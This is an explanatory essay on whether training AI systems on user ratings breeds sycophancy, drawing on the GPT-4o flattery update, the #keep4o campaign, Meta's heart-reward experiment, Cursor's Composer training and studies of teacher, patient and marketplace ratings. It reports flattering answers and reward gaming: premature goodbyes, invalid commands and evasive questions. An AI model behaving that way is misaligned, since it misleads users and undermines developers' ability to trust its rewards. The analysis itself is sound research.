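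Labelling an AI as an AI can even lower people's resistance to persuasion when they can reply. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI, presented as either a person or an AI, tried to change participants' minds. Participants argued less when they were told it was an AI, because they thought it could not be persuaded, and they changed their minds more. When the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, they argued more and the labelled AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared with one-way messages, which may explain why the label made no difference with the single replies that Cheng and colleagues used.

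Tools for checking facts look more promising. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that in an experiment by Liao and Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Verification tools could make them more sceptical. But people have nothing to look up when a chatbot tells them that their feelings are justified. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about the effects of flattery would change which chatbot people prefer.

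### When people welcome disagreement

Some people want candour. More than 45% of those who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots preferred the neutral or the challenging one. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* mentions a survey whose respondents wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. People's stated general preferences may be a better guide to their interests than the responses they reward in the moment, although people also find it easier to welcome criticism before they receive any.

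How criticism is delivered matters too. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against the most polarised political views of 1,035 American adults, whose positions became less extreme. When the chatbot also listened actively, participants showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk again with people or AIs who disagreed with them. This comparison was between ways of disagreeing, so it doesn't show whether people would like a considerate critic as much as a flatterer. But it suggests that developers can narrow the gap in approval between the two without giving up the disagreement.

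Most of these experiments also compare strong agreement with strong disagreement. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubt that the case against sycophancy is complete, and are testing how people respond to different amounts of it.

### Three weeks of flattery

Nearly all the results above come from single sittings. If users adapt and grow tired of compliments over time, those results would exaggerate the problem. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best test of this. They assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm.

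Users of the agreeable chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went by, although it remembered nothing between conversations. They also continued to find it more helpful than users of the other chatbots found theirs. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they spent as much time with others as before, and their emotional well-being was no different. This small harm would probably not show up in a chatbot's ratings, because someone who finds their friends a little less satisfying has no obvious reason to blame the chatbot.

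Ibrahim and colleagues do not know whether these effects would grow or level off over months or years. The ratings companies collect on real conversations can cover longer periods, but they usually record what someone thought of a single answer. Even in the three-week trial, participants rated each conversation as soon as it ended, before they could act on the advice.

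## What happened when companies optimised for user feedback

Some AI companies have trained their products on customers' ratings and published accounts of the results. These accounts cover far more people than any experiment could recruit, and those people were using the products for their own purposes. But the companies decided what to measure and what to publish.

### A thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT

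In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For an update that it finished releasing on 25 April, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

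OpenAI thinks the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Giving ratings more weight can reverse which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. The honest answer leads by 0.25 points if ratings make up 10% of the total reward, but trails by 0.25 if they make up 30%.

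Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give rival versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said this version felt off because it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

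The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery. They measured the same kind of thumbs-up that the model had trained on, along with users' choices between answers and how much they used the chatbot. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on all of these.

### Why complaints exposed the fault

Users began complaining as soon as the update came out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

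User ratings had therefore helped to cause a fault that user complaints helped to expose. One reason for the difference is that a rating covers a single answer. Someone may give one compliment a thumbs-up, then grow suspicious after the tenth. They can then test the suspicion, as the user with the cereal cafe did, and post the result for others to compare with their own. Users can also explain what is wrong in a complaint, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. And OpenAI had not trained the model to avoid complaints, so its training did not reward it for preventing them while keeping the flattery.

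People complain only about things they dislike. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These users were not complaining, though their emails did alert the company to new behaviour. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

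Complaints also seem to have worked better against a sudden change than a gradual one. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over faults in a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to let some volunteers try updates early. The promise about blocking releases matters most here because it lets testers override users' ratings.

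### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. The software developer Simon Willison noted that users got no transition period. Some of them protested on X under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI promised to bring the old model back for paying users. OpenAI (2026) said that their feedback had shaped the personality of later models, and announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people. The share among paying users must have been higher, since only they could choose it.

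The campaigners may have known something about the model's value that OpenAI had missed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. The table covers the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to changes. A post could appear in two rows.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust in the model or a continuing relationship with it | 37% |
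| Its manner or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support or a history of working together | 11% |

In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% in which they wanted it to keep or restore the model. Wu concludes that a newer model does not necessarily replace what people valued in the old one, and that companies should consider users' experience before retiring a model. The percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, using one human reader on 200 posts.

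The campaign can also be read the opposite way, as a symptom of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats it as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss", and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, GPT-4o had given some users the attachment that led them to defend it, just as the recommender had given Bob the tastes on which his satisfaction depended.

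Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found some support for both readings in 1,482 English posts from August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for practical purposes such as creative work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have shaped these figures. Lai argues that the forced switch turned private grievances into a protest about rights.

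The posts alone don't show which reading is right. Someone who had built a business around GPT-4o and someone who had become dependent on it because of its flattery could both sincerely say that nothing else would do. It would help to know how each fared some months after losing it. The demands for notice and an explanation are less open to doubt, because a person who misjudges a chatbot can still reasonably object to losing it overnight.

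The two episodes also show that complaints can push a company in opposite directions. The people who complained in April wanted less flattery, but those who complained in August wanted the warmer model back. By October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

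### Hearts at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. Meta ran a cleaner test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The company trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' approval, then randomly assigned users to them.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot could show approval by holding a finger on a message to add a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts as their measure of approval partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. That doesn't show that pleasing answers made people stay, since keen users may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using the chatbot.

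They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained each version of the chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
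| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million messages. The fall in helpfulness is also modest. The score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, and an answer that scores 0.25 points lower than another should lose to it in about 56% of comparisons. Still, these figures do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

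The goodbyes are the clearest case of gaming. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a conversation they had already enjoyed. The version with a weight of 0.3 ended conversations that users had not finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

Han and colleagues report no visible gaming in the version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts. But it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the version with no weight on hearts, and both versions trained on hearts asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them. The lower weight seems to have produced a milder form of the same behaviour, which a researcher reading a sample of answers could easily miss.

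However, most of the predicted gain in hearts also appeared among real users. In the version with the highest weight, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by about 33% and actual hearts rose by 28%, so the training did not succeed mainly by exploiting quirks of the reward model. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The change in tone could be a real improvement for some people who chat for company. It would be less welcome in an answer about a medical symptom, and Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

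The researchers limited the goodbyes by giving hearts less weight. They also suggest, but have not tested, rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, so that charm could not make up for a useless answer.

### Live training of a coding model

When Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on feedback from live users, the model gamed its reward by giving invalid commands and by asking questions instead of making risky edits. This happened even though programmers can often judge an answer more reliably than people who use chatbots for company, because code that doesn't work soon causes trouble.

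The invalid commands were advantageous because the developers left them out of the training data. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and a task has a 20% chance of success, trying it earns −0.6 points on average. A deliberately invalid command earns zero, so it is the better choice. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. An invalid command would then lose 1 point, so trying the task would be better.

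The questions were harder to deal with, because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous. Until the developers changed the reward, a quirk in its formula meant that asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had come to ask too few questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, partly by comparing them with simulated ones. Developers can imitate a computer quite faithfully, but not the person directing it, so training on simulated users builds in errors about what people want. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation corrects that score. With real users, Jackson and colleagues say, a model that raises its reward must be getting better if the reward truly captures what people want.

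That "if" assumes an answer to the objection that the reward may not capture what people want. The argument is more convincing for faults that show up quickly, since Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow as the model takes on longer tasks, making feedback rarer but clearer because users will be judging a finished result. Each new version also has to pass a set of standard coding tests before release, and a model that pleased users while writing worse code might fail these.

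In their live test, users kept more of the model's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied messages. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from shorter waits.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

The records from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor show what happens after a company trains on feedback. Ratings that a company has merely collected are also informative, because they show what such training would reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. They looked for three risks:

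- **Distorted beliefs.** The chatbot confirms a doubtful belief, for instance that the user's family is part of a conspiracy.
- **Borrowed judgements.** The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Borrowed actions.** The user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe risks were rare. The most common of the three kinds, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. A language model graded the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's, but this is a lenient test because it counts confusing "none" with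 "mild" as agreement.

The researchers then applied the same grading to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the sample average.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Judgements | Above average | Below average |
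| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The left-hand column matches the objection's prediction, and the pattern held across subjects. But these results show a risk of harm rather than actual harm. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message to her sister and gets a good one has every reason to be pleased. The researchers also didn't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may partly reflect people's lasting wish to defer to others.

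Ratings fell where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Some had sent messages that it wrote for them and later told it things like "it wasn't me". The drop is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified these cases largely from expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret following advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The researchers would not have counted anyone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation. The result shows that regret can show up in ratings, but not how often this happens.

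Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People told the chatbot that it had opened their eyes. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of their new beliefs, and most kept those beliefs. This limits what hindsight feedback can achieve, because a person who still holds a false belief will judge the consequences by it. For example, someone who believes in a conspiracy and loses a friend over a message about it may conclude that the friend was involved.

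Companies do not have to train directly on such ratings, so the researchers also tested a *preference model* (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that were especially likely to draw out risky answers, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger batches. The share of risky answers picked did not change much as the batches grew, whereas it should have risen if the preference model favoured such answers, as users appeared to.

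This result is better than expected from the raw ratings, but the preference model did not protect users either. The test was also limited, because the language model that judged which answers were risky was sometimes inconsistent, and choosing from 32 answers applies much less optimisation pressure than full training.

### Confounded causes, self-selected raters and uneven reporting

Only Meta's experiment isolates the effect of training on approval, and it measured heart reactions rather than how people fared weeks later. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's "early assessment" is that several changes may have combined to cause the fault, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced it to overweighting exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI removed only the ratings signal.

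Rated conversations are also unrepresentative, because, as Anthropic notes, users are more likely to rate a conversation that stands out as very good or very bad. This complicates one of the more worrying findings by Sharma and colleagues, that risky conversations made up a growing share of rated ones during 2025. Suppose 1,000 people each rate one conversation in a month. Of these, 500 are reporting that the chatbot failed at a task, and 20 had a risky conversation, which is 2%. If a better model cuts the failure reports to 100, the total falls to 600 and the same 20 risky conversations make up 3.3%. The rise did roughly coincide with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers could not determine the cause.

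Companies also learn about some failures more easily than others, and publish only some of what they learn. OpenAI explained the April update after users had complained in public, while Meta and Cursor described reward hacking by their models when they announced methods that had worked. A system that misled users without their noticing might get excellent ratings and no complaints, leaving its developers with no known failure to report. Even a frank account can leave out something important. OpenAI said the version it restored in April had "more balanced" responses, but did not mention that this version was also sycophantic.

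*ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. Outsiders may eventually learn more from these records. But OpenAI may have few measurements of how much its earlier models flattered people, because until the April update it did not test for sycophancy before releasing a model.

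## Evidence from schools, hospitals, rating platforms and public services

Long before AI companies trained models on thumbs-up ratings, institutions rewarded people for winning the approval of those they served. Many US universities consult students' evaluations when deciding on promotions, Medicare adjusts hospitals' pay partly on patients' survey answers, and voters keep or dismiss governments. Some records of this approval cover years, so researchers can compare what people approved of with what happened to them later. Most of the studies measure the gap between approval and benefit, but only a few also show whether pressure to win approval widened it.

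### Students' ratings and later learning

Students usually choose their professors, and a professor who attracts able students can look effective without teaching well. At the US Air Force Academy, the registrar randomly assigns students to sections of compulsory courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. They focused on introductory calculus, where every section had the same syllabus and exam. One professor marked the first question for the whole year group, another marked the second, and so on, so a professor could not get good ratings by marking generously.

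Every student then had to take further courses in mathematics and engineering, including those who went on to study humanities. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each calculus professor's effect on students' scores in calculus and in the later courses. They compared both effects with students' ratings of how well the professor had helped them learn. Highly rated professors tended to produce better calculus scores (a rank correlation of 0.36) and worse scores later (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the ratings.

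Trusting these ratings would do little harm. A professor one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised students' scores in those courses by about 5% of a standard deviation. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, choosing a professor rated one standard deviation above average would lower later scores by about 1.6% of a standard deviation, or roughly a fifth of a point out of 100.

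Carrell and West's summary says that professors who excel at raising current scores harm later achievement, but their estimates are less firm. They imply that −14% of a professor's effect on calculus scores carried over to later courses, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the gains did not last. In an earlier version of the study, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West said only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement.

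The cause is uncertain. Professors saw the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while senior ones taught more broadly. This would fit the results, since students of senior professors did worse in calculus but better afterwards. If this is right, students accurately judged how their current course was going but had not yet taken the later courses that would have shown them what they had missed.

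In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (2014), Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari report the same reversal at Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers who did more for students' later performance received worse evaluations. Their working paper puts the gap in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers at about 43% of a standard deviation. Evaluations also varied with the weather, which supports their explanation that students rate how much they enjoyed a course, but could equally mean that the ratings are very noisy.

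Both studies measured the gap between students' judgement and their interests, which is the objection's second premise. Neither tested whether professors changed their teaching to win better ratings. Even if no professor did, a university that promoted people on ratings alone would slightly favour those whose students learned less later.

### Patients' satisfaction and survival

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning from medicine. It used a national US survey in which patients said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall. Of 36,428 patients matched to death records, 1,396 died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher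 risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that unnecessary treatment might be responsible. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients are pleased. The most satisfied patients later spent 9% more on prescription drugs and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. The researchers also cite a finding that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order scans for acute back pain, which is closer to evidence of gaming than anything in their own data.

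Fenton and colleagues anticipated the objection that seriously ill people may rely on and appreciate their doctors more. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and when the researchers excluded those in poor health with several chronic diseases, the extra risk rose to 44%.

In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues used the same survey but separated deaths that medical care can prevent from deaths that it cannot. The link between satisfaction and mortality was significant for unpreventable deaths and for all deaths together, but not for preventable deaths, where one would expect it mainly to appear if poor care were killing satisfied patients. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient had a significant link to mortality, as one would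 expect if doctors gave more time to people who were dying. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single year's answer is weak evidence of the care someone received over several years.

This does not rule out the possibility that pleasing patients harms them. There may have been too few preventable deaths to detect a link, and a death from needless surgery might not count as preventable under the usual definitions. Still, the mortality figure is weak evidence of such harm.

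Other research mostly finds that patients report better experiences where the quality of care is higher. Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found positive links between patient experience and both safety and effectiveness more often than no link. King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, a review of 30 studies. Seven studies found consistent positive links, six found none and 17 had mixed results. No study found that patients reported worse experiences where care was safer. All six studies that found no link used measures of overall satisfaction, but so did some that found a link, so this only hints that specific questions work better. None of the 30 studies was a randomised trial, and King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

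Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2015) explain in *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?* that the standard US surveys ask about things for which patients are the best or only source, such as whether a doctor listened or an appointment started on time. The surveys' designers do not claim that patients can judge surgery, and other measures cover technical quality. In 2014, patients' answers made up 30% of the performance score in Medicare's payment scheme for hospitals, which limited how much a hospital could gain just by pleasing patients.

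Anhang Price and colleagues also argue that doctors need not give in to patients to keep them satisfied. Patients' assessments depend more on how a doctor communicates than on whether they get the treatment they wanted, and a doctor can refuse a request without losing goodwill by discussing the reasons for it and proposing an alternative. They knew of no published evidence that providers had raised their scores on these surveys through inappropriate care. However, they helped develop the surveys, so they have an interest in the answer, and a lack of published evidence is weaker evidence than a trial that looked for the effect and did not find it.

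### Ratings that rise because people are kind

Unlike the raters in the cases so far, those in online marketplaces may not say what they think. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that average ratings had risen substantially in five marketplaces. They had detailed records for one, where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Its average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars between 2007 and 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

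Ratings might have risen partly because the workers got better. To find out how much of the rise this explained, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments. They then applied it to later comments to estimate how many stars those would have earned by the earlier standard. More than half of the increase over six years came from employers lowering their standards. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If comments had also become kinder, the true inflation was larger than estimated.

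For ten months, the marketplace also asked employers for private feedback that workers and other employers would not see. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire, 28.4% still gave four stars or more in public. Over this period, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose.

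Then the marketplace began to publish the private scores, averaged over several employers so that workers could not tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, although the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation, because the employers remained anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to hurt workers' chances of finding work. As low scores became rarer, each one did more damage, which made employers more reluctant to give them.

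Unlike flattery, this required nothing from the workers. Employers saw the effects of their ratings and changed their standards, as adaptive evaluators can, but the change made the ratings less informative. The standards changed because the ratings had consequences, so a platform cannot easily give feedback more weight and keep it equally candid.

Inflated ratings can still separate good sellers from bad ones. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with over 95% likelihood. Suppose good sellers get a perfect score 99% of the time and poor ones 80%. A buyer who trusts only sellers with at most one imperfect score in 25 will classify about 97% of each kind correctly, even though both kinds get mostly perfect scores. Inflation does more harm to comparisons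 over time. A company whose average rating climbed for five years could conclude that its product had improved when raters had only lowered their standards.

### Voters, relief and preparedness

Elections are also a form of feedback, and politicians cannot ignore them as they can ratings. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined results from more than 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no effect on the vote on average.

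Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Federal spending moved in the direction voters rewarded. The table gives spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It excludes grants to fire departments, because after 2001 most of them concerned terrorism.

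| Election | Disaster relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Including those grants, preparedness spending in 2004 was $3.55, still far below relief spending. The trend is consistent with politicians learning what wins votes, but it could have other causes. Emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from criticism of the government's treatment of earlier disaster victims, which is itself a kind of feedback. The apparent electoral reward for relief may also partly reflect where presidents chose to send the money, since earlier research had found political motives behind nearly half of federal relief payments.

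Healy and Malhotra list several reasons why voters might overlook preparedness. A relief cheque arrives soon after the disaster and has the current government's name on it, while a levee may not prevent a flood until years after the president who funded it has left office, and even then voters don't see the damage it prevented. Relief also goes largely to individuals, whereas a levee's benefits are shared by everyone it protects.

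In two large surveys of Americans reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Many respondents brought up prevention before the researchers had mentioned it. Survey answers don't commit anyone to paying, but ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters cannot reward a government's spending on prevention because they seldom learn about it. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give legislators little reason to publicise prevention. Bechtel and Mannino, whose related study is described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), trace opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken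 information about its advantages rather than to a lack of experience with disasters.

The two findings are compatible because voters give one verdict on a whole presidency, based on whatever they happened to notice, while researchers can ask about prevention specifically in a survey. The same public can therefore give poor feedback through votes and much better feedback through surveys.

### Villagers as inspectors

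Community monitoring puts the proposal to ask affected people directly into practice. It has had the most hopeful result in this section, followed by one of the most discouraging. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reports a randomised trial in rural Uganda in which local organisations held two rounds of village meetings about the public clinic, encouraging villagers to get involved in its work and helping them hold its staff to account. The trial covered 50 clinics and about 5,000 households in nine districts, according to J-PAL, a research centre that catalogues such experiments.

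A year later, villagers were monitoring the clinics more and the staff appeared to be working harder. According to GSDRC's summary of the 2007 working paper, use of general outpatient services was 16% higher than in the comparison villages, and child deaths were 1.7 percentage points lower. If the reduction in deaths held across all the communities the clinics served, the meetings prevented about 550 deaths of children under five.

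Fifty clinics is a small sample for such a large effect. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) repeated the experiment with 376 health centres in 16 districts and more than 14,000 households. The quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction improved modestly. But people did not use the clinics more, child mortality did not fall, and the researchers found no sign that villagers' monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment. Child mortality in Uganda had dropped a great deal in the decade between the trials, so there may have been less for the meetings to achieve. The larger trial deserves more weight as evidence on whether community monitoring saves lives.

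Information about a clinic's performance may also matter. In a 2017 follow-up, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson found that the gains from the original programme had lasted, but that a cheaper version without this information had no effect. They suggest that villagers without it could not tell which shortcomings were the staff's fault. Raffler and colleagues gave people such information and still found little effect, so it is at most one of several factors.

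Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared participation with professional inspection in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate their cost, then used the difference from the reported cost as a measure of theft. In some villages, officials knew that government auditors would certainly check the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. This reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. In others, Olken invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of these villages he also gave out anonymous comment forms. More people came and spoke, but on average the theft hardly changed.

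The invitations reduced the theft of wages but had no effect on the theft of materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken's explanation is that each labourer has a personal reason to complain about missing pay, while no particular person loses from a thin layer of gravel. Missing pay is also easier to notice, because a labourer knows what he was paid but can't see how deep the gravel goes. The comment forms reduced theft when schools distributed them, but not when village officials did.

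Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a favour that the auditors were less likely to penalise. Replacing villagers with experts therefore shifted the gaming to hiring, though the village still got more road for its money.

### When feedback tracked quality

The most useful comparisons involve the same people giving good feedback in one respect and poor feedback in another, because differences between groups of people cannot explain the difference in quality. These comparisons suggest three conditions.

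Feedback was more reliable when people could see the result. Villagers noticed missing wages but not missing gravel. Patients are asked whether the doctor listened, and they are the best available witnesses to that. Research on disaster spending suggests that what people can see depends partly on what institutions choose to publish.

Students' ratings were higher when they learned more in the current course, but slightly lower when the course helped them more a year or two later. Delay is hard to separate from visibility here, because students can't see a result that hasn't happened yet. But even when a delayed benefit arrives, people may not know whom to credit.

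**Raters were candid when it had no consequences for them.** Employers were franker when their scores had no effect on the worker. Villagers' comment forms worked when they bypassed the officials under scrutiny. Employers inflated their ratings even though they did not depend on the workers, so dependence on the person being rated, as when a village has only one clinic, is not the only danger.

These conditions come from a handful of studies that were designed to test other things, and meeting them guarantees little. In the larger Ugandan trial, people used the service and could observe it, but the trial's meetings still did not produce effective pressure. Somebody must also have the power and the motive to act on the feedback.

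Judged by these conditions, it is better to ask users of AI systems whether the code ran or the booking existed than whether the advice was wise. There is less reason to trust feedback about systems that people depend on, such as a chatbot that someone treats as a friend.

### Professionals and trained systems

A strong optimiser may exploit the weaknesses of feedback further than people in these institutions do. A professor who wanted better ratings could try perhaps a few changes a year, while a training run can compare many thousands of answers and keep whatever scores well. Professors and doctors also have norms, reputations and licences to protect, and many doctors would refuse to prescribe a harmful drug even if they knew it would please the patient. A trained system has only the restraint its developers gave it, and the simulated therapy experiments showed that training on approval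 can weaken that restraint.

Some of the problems in these settings may be milder with AI. Employers inflated ratings to avoid harming a person's livelihood, but a user who gives a chatbot's answer a low rating doesn't cost anyone their job. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in impersonal settings, such as ratings of products on Amazon. A company could also extend its A/B tests to compare users' ratings with how the same users fare a year later, which most universities cannot do with their students.

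## Whether asking more people helps

A thousand raters should be harder to game than one, because some users enjoy compliments while others distrust them, and one annotator may catch an error that another misses. Asking more people works well against mistakes that differ from person to person, but much less well against mistakes that most people make. A larger group may also include people who want to distort the result.

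### The jury theorem

The classic argument for large groups is a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. In its simplest form, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that members vote independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold, the chance of a correct majority rises towards 100% as the group grows.

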